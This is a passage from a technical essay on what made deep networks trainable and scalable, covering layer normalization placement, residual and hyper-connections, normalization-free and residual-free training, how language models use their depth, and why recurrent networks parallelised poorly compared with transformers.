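| After the block | 4,000 | about 34 |
| After the block | 500 | 31.16 |
| After the block | 500, with twice the maximum learning rate | 2.77 |
| After the block | none | 8.45 |
| Before the block | none | about 34 |

The pre-normalized model also learned faster, needing 9 passes through the data to match what the post-normalized model reached in 15. Xiong and colleagues reported a 40% speed-up on BERT, a language model from Google. They trained the pre-normalized version at a learning rate that made the post-normalized one diverge.

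Their explanation concerns the gradient at the start of training. Layer normalization divides its input by the input's size, so it scales the gradient passing back through it by the same factor. With post-normalization, that input is about the same size at any depth, and the gradient near the output stays large. With pre-normalization, every block adds to the running sum, whose squared size grows in proportion to the number of layers L, so the final normalization divides the gradient by about √L. Their proof covers a simplified transformer, but they also measured gradients in real ones with 6 to 14 layers each for reading and writing. The gradient near the output stayed at about 1.6 with post-normalization and fell as layers were added with pre-normalization.

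According to *A Survey of Transformers* (2021), post-normalized models often diverge but usually perform better than pre-normalized ones when they converge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), cited by Xiong and colleagues, suggested that pre-normalized models gain the advantage as the number of layers increases. A developer who chooses pre-normalization may therefore accept a slightly worse small model in order to train a deeper one. Loss spikes can still occur in very large runs that use pre-normalization.

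### Depth in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and seeing the results. Language and image models had long used dozens or hundreds of layers, but networks for controlling simulated robots typically had two to five, and making them deeper had brought little or no gain. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) combined residual connections, layer normalization and Swish, a smoother alternative to ReLU. The agents were trained without demonstrations, using contrastive reinforcement learning. In this method, a network called the critic learns to tell which later states belong to the same attempt as a given action, and a second network, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic rates as leading to the goal.

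Wang and colleagues trained networks of different depths on ten simulated tasks and measured how many of 1,000 time steps the agent spent near its goal. Increasing the depth from 4 layers to 64 raised the score from 308 to 762 on an easy task with a robot arm, and from 12.6 to 649 on a task with a humanoid body. The largest improvement they report, a factor of 1,051, is less meaningful because the starting score was 0.06.

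Performance often jumped at particular depths. The humanoid with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 layers it walked upright. With 256 layers it learned to get over a wall in a maze. A 1,024-layer critic did better still on that maze, but Wang and colleagues kept the actor at 512 layers because its loss exploded at the start of training when it had 1,024. Training time on the maze rose from about 3 hours with 4 layers to 134 hours with 1,024.

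Removing layer normalization made the results much worse, so the remedies of 2015 and 2016 were necessary here, but they were not sufficient. Standard methods that learn from estimates of future reward gained nothing from more than four layers, and some got worse. When the agents learned from fixed recordings instead of their own attempts, performance fell sharply with depth in two of three environments. The data mattered too, because a deep network that learned only from a shallow network's attempts did about as badly as a shallow learner. Depth also let the agents use more compute through larger batches, which improved the deeper networks but made little difference to the 4-layer ones.

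### A richer path that became unstable

For almost a decade, most large models kept the residual connection in its original form. In 2024, Zhu, Huang and colleagues proposed hyper-connections, which replace the single skip path with several parallel streams, usually four, and mix them at every layer with a small learned matrix. This adds almost no FLOPs. But the learned matrix replaces the identity, so over many layers the signal is multiplied by the product of all these matrices and can again grow or shrink as β^L.

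*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in a 27-billion-parameter language model at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In the worst case, the product of the matrices amplified the signal about 3,000 times, and the loss jumped after around 12,000 updates. The model has 30 layers with two blocks each, so an average factor of only 1.14 per block is enough to reach 3,000 across all 60 blocks.

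Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, restricts each mixing matrix to non-negative entries in which every row and every column sums to one. Each output stream is then a weighted average of the input streams, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The product of any number of such matrices has the same property, so the signal cannot grow with depth. With a single stream, the matrix is the number 1, and the design becomes an ordinary residual connection. The software enforces the rule only approximately, by alternately rescaling the rows and columns 20 times, and the largest amplification Xie and colleagues measured was about 1.6.

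The constrained model ended with a loss 0.021 lower than the same model with ordinary residual connections, and answered 63.4% of MMLU questions correctly against 59.0%. If its reducible loss was around 1 and the scaling exponent 0.1, getting the same reduction by scaling would take about 24% more compute. Training took 6.7% longer because the extra streams move more data to and from memory. The advantage shrank only slightly between models of 3 billion and 27 billion parameters, so at these sizes the method acts as a modest efficiency multiplier.

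The evidence that unconstrained hyper-connections hit a ceiling is weaker than the factor of 3,000 suggests. The unstable model still finished training and beat the one with ordinary connections on all eight benchmarks, scoring 63.0% on MMLU. The experiment was also small for a large language model. The model used 4.1 billion of its 27 billion parameters for each token and trained on 262 billion tokens, so the 6 × N × D rule gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1% of Chinchilla's compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has since used the constrained version in its larger models.

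Other researchers accept the diagnosis but criticise the fix. *KromHC* (2026) objects that 20 rounds of rescaling do not guarantee that every row and column sums to one, and that the method needs specially written code to run fast. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that this constraint restores stability but limits how the streams can mix, even when it is met exactly.

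## Can deep networks be trained without residual connections or normalization?

Researchers have trained networks with thousands of layers without normalization, and some of these without residual connections as well. They learned how only several years after the two techniques appeared, and in language models, removing residual connections still lowers accuracy or requires more compute. This complicates the removal test, because when He and colleagues removed the residual connections from their 34-layer network, they could replace them only with techniques available in 2015.

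Some substitutes for residual connections or normalization make a deep network trainable but leave it performing far worse than the standard one. If a network with a substitute matches the standard one using the same compute, the original technique adds nothing beyond the substitute. If it needs several times the compute to match, the original technique is an efficiency multiplier relative to that substitute.

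### Removing normalization

Normalization has been easier to replace than residual connections. Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, traced the need for it to the starting parameters. Under the 2/n rule, the output of each residual block has about the same variance as its input, so adding the input back doubles the variance. A 110-layer network has 54 blocks, which multiply the variance by 2^54 and the typical size of the numbers by its square root, 2^27, or about 134 million. Normalization limits this growth.

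Fixup removes the growth at the source. It multiplies the starting parameters inside each block by

L^(−1/(2m−2)),

where L is the number of blocks and m the number of layers in each. For the 110-layer network, the factor is 54^(−1/2), or about 0.14. Zhang and colleagues chose this scale because an update to any block pushes the network's output in nearly the same direction, so each block should supply only 1/L of the total change. Fixup also sets the last layer of each block to zero, so that the block at first passes its input through unchanged.

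Using Fixup, Zhang and colleagues trained networks of up to 10,000 layers on CIFAR-10 at the learning rate standard for batch normalization. After one pass through the data, these networks were as accurate as batch-normalized ones, though this measures only early learning, not final accuracy. In full training, a 110-layer network converged as fast as its normalized counterpart but ended with a higher test error. They thought batch normalization was probably also discouraging memorisation, and when they added other techniques to do this, Fixup matched batch normalization on ImageNet. Fixup also did better than layer normalization in transformers that translate text.

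*High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (Brock et al., 2021) stabilized large-batch training with adaptive gradient clipping, which shrinks gradients that are too large. The resulting models were more accurate than the best batch-normalized ones and trained faster.

In transformers, a simple function can take the place of normalization. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) proposes Dynamic Tanh, which replaces each number x with

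γ × tanh(αx) + β,

where α, β and γ are learned. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so extreme values cannot pass through, and the layer does not have to calculate a mean or a standard deviation. According to *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025), Dynamic Tanh performs as well as normalization, and a similar function called Derf does better than layer normalization on images, speech and DNA sequences. The paper attributes most of the gain to better generalization rather than a closer fit to the training data. The gain may therefore be smaller in large language models, which see most of their training text only once and have little chance to memorise it.

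### Removing residual connections from image networks

In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018), Xiao, Bahri and colleagues trained 10,000-layer convolutional networks without normalization or residual connections by choosing the starting parameters carefully. They calculated how signals travel through a random network with very many channels. If the parameters start too small, different inputs become indistinguishable as they pass through the layers, and gradients vanish. If the parameters start too large, tiny differences between inputs grow chaotically, and gradients explode. At the boundary between these regimes, signals can pass through any number of layers. In experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the depths at which networks could be trained matched the theory's predictions.

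Starting on the boundary keeps the signal's size constant only on average. A random layer still stretches some directions and shrinks others, and these distortions compound with depth. Xiao and colleagues therefore used orthogonal matrices, which leave the length of every vector unchanged. In their first version, networks with thousands of layers fitted the training images perfectly, but test accuracy fell as depth increased, likely because very deep networks preserved only the most uniform patterns in an image. A second version, Delta-Orthogonal initialization, preserved the other patterns too, and test accuracy no longer fell with depth.

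Xiao and colleagues showed that 10,000-layer networks can be trained, but they claimed only that the extra layers did no harm, not that they helped. These networks also trained much more slowly than residual ones.

*Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens et al., 2021) narrowed the gap in speed with a method called Deep Kernel Shaping, which combines carefully chosen starting parameters, adjusted activation functions and small changes to the architecture. With this method, residual networks without normalization trained on ImageNet at about the normal speed using stochastic gradient descent, and ended only slightly less accurate. Networks without residual connections did about as well, but only with K-FAC, an optimiser that also estimates how the gradient changes as the parameters change. Each K-FAC update takes more arithmetic than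 a plain one, so K-FAC would use more compute even if it made the same progress per update.

### Removing residual connections from transformers

Attention makes transformers harder to train without residual connections. Each attention layer replaces a token's numbers with a weighted average over the tokens it can see, and repeated averaging makes the tokens alike. Suppose a text has two tokens. The first attends only to itself, and the second splits its weight equally between the two. Every layer then halves the difference between them, leaving about one 69-billionth of it after 36 layers. Researchers call this rank collapse. Normalization does not solve it, because rescaling each token's numbers separately leaves the tokens alike. A residual connection keeps the tokens distinct by adding each token's own numbers back after the averaging.

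Bobby He, Martens and colleagues (*Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, 2023) confirmed that a standard 36-block transformer does not train without residual connections, even with normalization. Its training loss stalled at around 7.5. They then initialized attention so that the similarity between tokens decays exponentially with distance and no layer makes all the tokens the same. With this change, transformers trained without residual connections or normalization. On C4, a large collection of web text, a 32-block model reached the training loss of a standard transformer after about five times as many updates.

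When Bobby He and colleagues removed only normalization and kept a reweighted residual connection, the model matched the standard one after the same number of updates. The factor of five therefore comes from removing the residual connection.

They also tested whether more depth helped without the skip path. The table gives the training loss on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Updates | 36 blocks | 72 blocks | 108 blocks |
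|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 3.42 |
| 400,000 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 2.21 |

The 72-block network overtook the 36-block one only in the longest run, and each of its updates takes about twice as much compute. At similar compute, the shallower network did much better. The 108-block network had a loss of 2.78 after 400,000 updates, which took about 1.2 times as much compute as the million updates that brought the 36-block network to 2.20. The substitute made deep transformers trainable, but adding depth was an inefficient use of compute in these runs.

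Shallower transformers also learn better with residual connections. In a small experiment, *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) found that residual connections lowered training error at 2, 6 and 10 layers, and that the error fell further as layers were added.

Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues argued in *Always Skip Attention* (2025) that attention is "uniquely dependent" on residual connections, unlike the convolutional networks before it. Ji, Martens and colleagues then trained vision transformers without residual connections in *Cutting the Skip* (2025) by changing only the starting parameters. Their models did better than standard ones on tasks that require a prediction for every part of an image. But the method struggled beyond about 12 layers, according to a later paper by some of the same researchers.

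*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models with 24 layers. The method combines orthogonal starting parameters, an adjustment to attention at each depth, and KL Shampoo, a second-order optimiser. After the same number of updates, the models without residual connections answered an average of 43.5% of questions correctly across eight benchmarks, compared with 44.9% and 45.2% for two standard models.

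The model without residual connections also trained more slowly, completing 1.70 updates per second against 4.77 for a standard model trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The optimiser caused most of the slowdown. With Muon, which needs less compute, the same model ran at 4.60 updates per second but ended with a higher loss. AdamW became harder to use as the models got deeper.

Ji and colleagues also found that removing the skip path helped the model stay accurate at low precision, because the skip path tends to preserve extreme values, which are hard to represent with few bits. When they stored the parameters in 8 bits and the numbers passing between layers in 6, the model without residual connections kept an average accuracy of 41.4%, while the standard ones fell to 38.0% and 34.8%.

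### Do language models use their depth?

Techniques for training deeper networks make more compute usable only if the added layers improve the model. Several studies suggest that the later layers of language models contribute less than the early ones.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed those outputs little and hardly affected predictions for later tokens, but it still affected the prediction of the current token. They concluded that the second half mostly refines the current prediction. The model did not do more of its work in deeper layers when the problems were harder.

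They also compared two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, by predicting the larger model's activations from the smaller model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

The residual path may itself contribute to this. In pre-normalized transformers, each block's output is about the same size at the start of training, but the running sum grows with depth, so later blocks change its direction less. The usual penalty on large parameters makes it harder for later blocks to compensate by producing larger outputs. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) cites research that attributes ineffective deep layers to a related growth in variance. In its own experiments, removing early layers sharply reduced performance, and deeper layers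 contributed less directly.

Estimates of how many layers a model uses depend heavily on the measure. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers. They looked for the layer at which the model's updates switch from erasing information in the running sum to reinforcing it. In most cases, this layer was between 55% and 75% of the way through the model, with no clear trend as models grew or tasks got harder. Another measure, based on when the model's most likely next tokens begin to resemble its final ones, gave 86% to 97%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

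Other experiments found more flexible use of depth. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that early layers predict common tokens, which later layers replace with ones that fit the context. The first token of a longer answer needed more layers than the rest. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), models fine-tuned with few constraints on a relational reasoning task used more layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small models trained from scratch on mathematics, so training may partly explain the rigid use of depth.

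The extra layers can still lower the loss by refining a prediction, so none of these studies shows that they are useless. Csordás and colleagues also compared 132 open models and found that deeper ones scored better, with diminishing returns, even after controlling for other aspects of size.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, estimated how quickly the returns diminish. They split the model-size term of the Chinchilla formula into separate terms for the width m and the number of layers ℓ:

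L = E + A/m^0.98 + B/ℓ^1.2 + C/D^0.30.

They estimate the depth exponent at 1.2, plus or minus 0.3. They think the loss falls this way because most layers make similar corrections with different errors, and those errors partly cancel when added together. Doubling the depth doubles the arithmetic per token and cuts the depth term to 0.44 of its value. Using the same extra arithmetic for width makes the network only about 1.4 times wider and cuts the width term to 0.71 of its value. Which change lowers the loss more depends on the size of each term. On this fit, though, extra layers keep lowering the loss, whereas they raised it in plain networks before residual connections.

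### Which remedies were enabling, and when?

The table gives the year in which these studies first reached each result.

| Remedy removed | Network trains | Matches at extra cost | Matches at about the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization, image networks | 2015, to about 100 layers | – | 2019 |
| Normalization, transformers | 2019 | – | 2019 for translation, 2023 for web text |
| Residual connections, convolutional networks | 2018, to 10,000 layers | 2021, with K-FAC | not shown |
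| Residual connections, transformers | 2023 | 2023, with five times the updates | 2025 for shallow vision transformers, not yet for language models |

The first entry refers to a 2015 method that adjusts each layer's starting parameters until its output has a variance of one. Zhang and colleagues found that it failed beyond 100 layers at the learning rate that batch normalization allows. Researchers in 2015 also had the 2/n rule, orthogonal starting parameters for fully connected networks, the gates of highway networks, and K-FAC. The theory of how signals travel through deep random networks developed from 2016 and was extended to convolutions in 2018.

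The chips of 2015 could have run Fixup and Delta-Orthogonal initialization, but no one knew the rules for them yet. Much of that knowledge came from trying to explain why residual networks and normalization work, so researchers might have taken longer to find it without them. On the other hand, researchers stuck at 20 or 30 layers would have had a stronger reason to look for alternatives. The time it took to find a substitute for a technique is therefore only a rough guide to how long progress would have stalled without that technique.

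Batch normalization was an enabling contribution for very deep image networks trained at high learning rates from 2015 until about 2019. Since then it has been optional, and developers can use it for convenience. Residual connections were enabling for deep convolutional networks until 2018, and now mainly let developers avoid slow training or an optimiser that needs more compute. For deep transformers they were enabling from 2017 to 2023. Compared with the substitutes available since then, they look more like an efficiency multiplier, of about five in the experiments by Bobby He and colleagues.

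That factor is uncertain at the scale of current language models. It may overstate the value of residual connections, because researchers have spent years tuning the rest of the transformer around them, but it could grow with compute. Ji and colleagues trained their 24-layer models on about 13 billion tokens, less than 1% of Chinchilla's training text. If the substitutes stop working between that scale and the largest training runs, residual connections are still an enabling contribution for the developers who spend the most.

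## Why could recurrent networks not spread their training over more chips?

Chips have to compute the layers of a deep network in order. In a recurrent network, they also have to process the tokens of a text in order. This made it hard to spread the training of an LSTM over many chips, and two of the largest recurrent models of 2016 used 32 and 96 GPUs. Researchers have since found ways to train recurrent networks in parallel, so the limit came partly from the algorithms of the time.

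### One token after another

To process a token, an LSTM layer needs the output of the layer below for that token and its own state from the previous token. If a network has 50 layers and the text has 1,000 tokens, the longest chain of steps that depend on one another is 1,049 steps long, because it runs through all 1,000 tokens and up the other 49 layers. In a transformer, each layer processes all the tokens at once, so the chain has about 50 steps.

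Both networks have 50,000 layer-steps to get through, counting one for each token in each layer. With enough chips, the transformer can do 1,000 of them at a time. The recurrent network can do some in parallel too, because the second layer can start on the first token while the first layer moves on to the next one, but it averages only about 48 at a time. For n tokens and N layers, the transformer can do

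(n + N − 1)/N

times as many steps at once, or about 21 times as many here. With only two layers the factor would be about 500.

Training also requires a backward pass from the last token to the first, which takes another 1,049 dependent steps. The chips have to keep the intermediate results for every token until the backward pass reaches it. Backpropagation through time, the standard way to train a recurrent network, treats it as a very deep network with one copy of each layer for every token, where all copies of a layer share the same parameters. The gradient can also shrink or grow at each step, as in a deep network without residual connections.

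Developers often truncate the chain by stopping the gradient after a fixed number of tokens, while still carrying the state forward through the whole text. In a 50-layer network, a limit of 20 tokens reduces the factor from 21 to 1.4. But updates then no longer account for how tokens more than 20 places back affected the prediction.

Vaswani and colleagues used a comparison like this to argue for attention. In the table, n is the number of tokens, d is how many numbers represent each token, k is the width of a convolutional filter and r is the size of a neighbourhood. O(n) means that a quantity grows in proportion to n, and O(1) means that it stays constant.

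| Layer | Arithmetic | Steps that must run in order | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | O(n² × d) | O(1) | O(1) |
| Recurrent | O(n × d²) | O(n) | O(n) |
| Convolutional | O(k × n × d²) | O(1) | O(log_k n) |
| Attention to r neighbours only | O(r × n × d) | O(1) | O(n/r) |

Convolutional layers also run in parallel, and two translation networks, ByteNet and ConvS2S, already used them when the transformer appeared. Attention added the short path in the last column. A signal can go from any token to any other in one layer, while a convolutional network needs a stack of layers to connect distant tokens. Vaswani and colleagues expected short paths to make long-range relationships easier to learn.

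A long chain of steps is a bigger problem because chips waste time working through it. In *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length*, Lim, Zhu and colleagues (2023) timed a small recurrent network, whose state was a single number, on a V100 GPU. The GPU took 8.7 seconds to process 16 sequences of a million steps at once, or 8.7 microseconds per step. At that speed, a chain of 1,049 steps takes only 9 milliseconds. The arithmetic in each step was trivial, so nearly all of that time was overhead. In 8.7 microseconds, a chip as fast as those that trained the first transformer could have done about 80 million operations.

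To make good use of a chip, developers therefore have it process many texts at once, so each step contains more arithmetic. The chip has to store the intermediate results for all of them, and Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits how many long texts fit. Spreading the texts over more chips gets around the memory limit, but it makes the batch larger.

### How large a batch is worth using

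Data parallelism, in which different chips train on different texts, works for any architecture, but its returns diminish beyond the critical batch size because the gradient estimate is already fairly accurate.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where this happens. They defined the gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is

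B_noise = (total variance of the gradient between examples) / (squared length of the true gradient).

If the loss is roughly quadratic around the current parameters and the learning rate is well chosen, an update with batch size B makes

1 / (1 + B_noise/B)

of the progress that a perfectly accurate gradient would allow. With a noise scale of 10,000, a batch of 1,000 gives 9% of the maximum, a batch of 10,000 gives 50% and a batch of 100,000 gives 91%. The first tenfold increase makes each update 5.5 times as effective, and the second less than twice as effective.

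For a whole training run, they derived a relation between the number of updates S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1.

S_min is the number of updates needed with very large batches, and E_min is the number of examples needed with very small ones. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. The formula gives the following trade-off.

| Batch size | Updates, relative to the minimum | Compute, relative to the minimum |
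|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 | 11 |

Raising the batch size from its critical value to ten times that value cuts the number of updates by 45% but uses 5.5 times as much compute.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula by training networks at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Averaged over training, the critical batch size was about 200 for handwritten digits, 15,000 for ImageNet photographs and 3 million frames for an agent playing the video game Dota 2 one-on-one. The formula fitted most runs well. The noise scale, which takes much less compute to measure, predicted the critical batch size only to within about a factor of ten.

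One network in the paper was a single-layer LSTM trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of shuffled sentences. Its critical batch size was about 700 tokens at the start of training and 100,000 later. (The paper calls the second figure an average in one place and the value at the end of the run in another.) Early in training, most texts push the parameters in the same direction, so a small sample is enough. Once the network has learned the common patterns, what it can still learn varies more from text to text.

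McCandlish and colleagues compared LSTMs of three sizes and found that the noise scale depended on the loss a network had reached and hardly at all on its size. Models that reach a lower loss should therefore be able to use bigger batches, which fits the much higher figure that Kaplan and colleagues later estimated for their largest transformers. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) called large batches "an important enabler" of the growth in training compute and predicted that harder tasks and more powerful models would allow even more data parallelism.

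Recurrence divides the parallelism that the batch size allows, rather than fixing a maximum number of chips. For example, a batch of 100,000 tokens can hold 100 texts of 1,000 tokens. A 50-layer transformer can do 100,000 layer-steps on this batch at once, and a recurrent network of the same depth about 4,800. That is a reduction by a factor of about 21, and the factor is larger in shallower networks. With Chinchilla's initial batch of 1.5 million tokens, the recurrent network could do about 72,000 layer-steps at once. The recurrent models of 2016 had few layers and small critical batch sizes, so the constraint was tighter for them than it would be for a large model now.

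### The chips behind the recurrent models of 2016

In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) trained LSTMs at Google on the same benchmark that McCandlish and colleagues later used. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss per word. Their best single model, with two layers and about a billion parameters, lowered the record from 51.3 to 30.0, a fall in loss from about 3.94 to 3.40. Training on 32 Nvidia K40 GPUs took 5 days to reach a perplexity of 35, 10 days to reach 32.5 and 3 weeks to get the best results.

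The GPUs worked asynchronously, each calculating a gradient from its own texts and updating the shared parameters without waiting for the others. Each batch had 128 streams of text, and Jozefowicz and colleagues truncated backpropagation after 20 words. If each GPU had its own batch of this size, the 32 GPUs were processing about 82,000 words at any moment, close to the critical batch size of 100,000 tokens measured two years later. The comparison is rough, because that measurement used a different LSTM and asynchronous updates are not equivalent to one large batch. But it suggests that returns would have diminished quickly with many more GPUs.

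They also ran into a memory limit. Their best models were the largest that fitted on one GPU.

Google's translation system, which Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) describe in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, got around that limit by splitting the model across GPUs. It had eight LSTM layers to read the source sentence and eight to write the translation. Each copy was spread over eight GPUs, with different layers on different GPUs, and 12 copies trained at once on different sentences. Basic training for English to French took about 6 days on 96 Nvidia K80 GPUs.

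Wu and colleagues designed the network so that its layers could overlap. A layer that reads from right to left has to wait until the layer below has finished the whole sentence. They calculated that using such layers throughout the reading half would have limited them to two GPUs, so they put one only at the bottom. They also connected attention to the bottom layer of the writing half, because connecting it to the top would have removed all the parallelism there. With eight layers and a 25-token sentence, the formula above gives a factor of only 4, so recurrence was much less of a handicap in translating single sentences than it would be with long documents.

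Recurrent networks had the depth problem too. Plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight, so Wu and colleagues added residual connections.

The table compares these runs with the larger of the first two transformers.

| Model | Chips | Training time | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jozefowicz and colleagues, language model | 32 K40 | 3 weeks | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
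| Wu and colleagues, English to French | 96 K80 | 6 days, then 3 days of refinement | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Vaswani and colleagues, large transformer | 8 P100 | 3.5 days | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The first estimate uses the K40 speed and the one-third utilisation that OpenAI assumed in "AI and Compute", and the other two come from Vaswani and colleagues. The first transformers used fewer chips and less compute than the recurrent systems they replaced, so their success did not yet show that the architecture could use more of either.

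OpenAI's estimate for the production version of Google's translation system was much higher, at 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 300 times the compute of the large transformer. This figure includes a factor of about 30 that is a guess at the effect of Google's larger internal datasets. If the estimate is roughly right, developers could put far more compute into a recurrent model than the published runs suggest, at least when the texts were single sentences and training data was plentiful.

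### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Parallelising a recurrence is easy if each new state is a linear function of the old one:

h_t = a_t × h_{t−1} + b_t,

where a_t and b_t depend on the input but not on the state. Suppose that the first step is h₁ = 2h₀ + 1 and the second is h₂ = 3h₁ + 4. Substituting one into the other gives h₂ = 6h₀ + 7, so a chip can merge the two steps without knowing h₁. At the same time, the chip can merge steps 3 and 4, steps 5 and 6, and so on, and then merge the merged steps. This procedure, called a parallel scan, finds all the states of a 1,000-token text in about 10 rounds, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Computer scientists described it in 1986.

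An LSTM does not have this form. Its gates depend on the previous state, so a_t is unknown until the chip has calculated h_{t−1}. One solution is to change the network. Three months after the transformer appeared, Martin and Cundy published *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* (2017), in which they used parallel scans to speed up several existing networks with linear recurrences by up to 9 times. They also built a linear variant of the LSTM and trained it on an artificial task that required information from a million steps earlier.

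State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, also keep the recurrence linear and put the non-linear steps elsewhere in the network. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) applies the idea to the LSTM and to the GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler network of the same type. It makes the gates depend only on the current input, so a parallel scan can handle the recurrence. Some of the limit therefore came from the LSTM's gates depending on the previous state, and researchers could remove that dependence while still passing a state from token to token.

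Lim and colleagues left the network unchanged and parallelised the calculation instead. They treated the 1,000 states of a text as the unknowns in 1,000 equations and solved all of them together with Newton's method. The procedure has four steps:

1. Guess every state, for example by setting them all to zero.
2. For every token at once, calculate the state that the recurrence gives from the guessed previous state, and record the difference from the guess.
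3. Approximate the recurrence near the guess by a linear one. The corrections to the states then follow a linear recurrence, which a parallel scan can solve.
4. Add the corrections and repeat from step 2 until the states stop changing.

The backward pass is already linear, so it needs only one scan.

The speed-up shrank as the state grew. For a GRU with a one-number state and a sequence of a million steps, the time fell from 8.7 seconds to 15 milliseconds, over 500 times faster. With 64 numbers in the state, the gain was only about 25%, because the method multiplies matrices, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the state's size. Lim and colleagues trained a GRU up to 22 times faster on recordings of worm movements with nearly 18,000 time points each, with accuracy similar to that of the same network trained the ordinary way. These were small time-series models, with far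 smaller states than language models need.

Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple applied the approach to language models in *ParaRNN* (2025). They redesigned the LSTM and the GRU so that the matrices have a simple structure and are quick to multiply. Their software ran up to 665 times faster than a plain loop over the tokens. They used it to train non-linear recurrent models with 7 billion parameters, which reached perplexities comparable to those of transformers and Mamba models of similar size.

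The factor of 665 probably overstates the gain over a system like Google's, whose layers already overlapped. The method saves time by keeping more chips busy, but it does extra arithmetic, so its compute-equivalent gain over the same network trained step by step is slightly below 1. The 7-billion-parameter network is a tenth of Chinchilla's size, so the result does not show that such networks could match transformers in the largest training runs. *Riccati State Space Models* (2026) describes a way to parallelise non-linear recurrences without repeated guesses.

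Hardware from 2017 could have run at least some of these methods, since Lim and colleagues ran their timing tests on the V100, a GPU from that year. Researchers lacked the method, as they had with the substitutes for normalization. According to Danieli and colleagues, the combination of Newton's method with parallel scans first appeared in their own 2023 work on image networks.

### What parallel networks give up

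Training in parallel may limit what a network can calculate. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single forward pass, if the precision of their numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Roughly, a computer with enough processors can solve these problems in a fixed number of steps, however long the input is. Merrill and Sabharwal attributed this limit to the transformer's parallel design and concluded that any model that developers can scale up massively will probably have similar limits.

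For example, a model might have to work out where each of five cups ends up after someone rearranges them repeatedly. A recurrent network can keep the current order in its state and update it after each move. Complexity theorists suspect, but have not proved, that the problem lies outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it in one pass for every number of moves. A transformer could still handle short sequences of moves, and longer ones with more layers.

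The theorem applies to a single pass. A model that writes out intermediate results makes a new pass for each token, and each pass can build on the tokens before it. Such a model can track the cups by writing down their order after every move, but this takes more time and compute when the model is in use. A parallel architecture therefore needs fewer sequential steps in training, but the model may need some of them later.

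Parallel methods for recurrent networks still face the trade-off. Danieli and colleagues cite theoretical work that found linear recurrences, including those in state-space models, to be less expressive than non-linear ones. For non-linear recurrences, Newton's method is guaranteed to find the right states only after as many rounds as there are tokens, which would be no faster than processing the text in order. Three rounds were always enough in Danieli and colleagues' experiments, which is good for speed but also suggests that the networks they trained were not using their recurrence for calculations that need a thousand steps in a row.

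## Was the transformer an enabler, a multiplier, or both?

Most published comparisons treat the transformer as an efficiency multiplier. Researchers estimate how many times more compute an LSTM or another older network would need to match it, and their estimates range from about 7 to about 350. Much of the spread comes from comparing the networks at different amounts of compute. The case for calling the transformer an enabler depends on whether a developer could have trained the older network with that much compute, which the calculations mostly leave out.

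### Training costs in the 2017 paper

Vaswani and colleagues compared their transformers with earlier systems on two translation benchmarks. The table gives BLEU scores and estimated training compute for some of these systems. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained networks, and ConvS2S is a convolutional network.

| System | English–German: BLEU | English–German: FLOP | English–French: BLEU | English–French: FLOP |
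|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Google's LSTM system, ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
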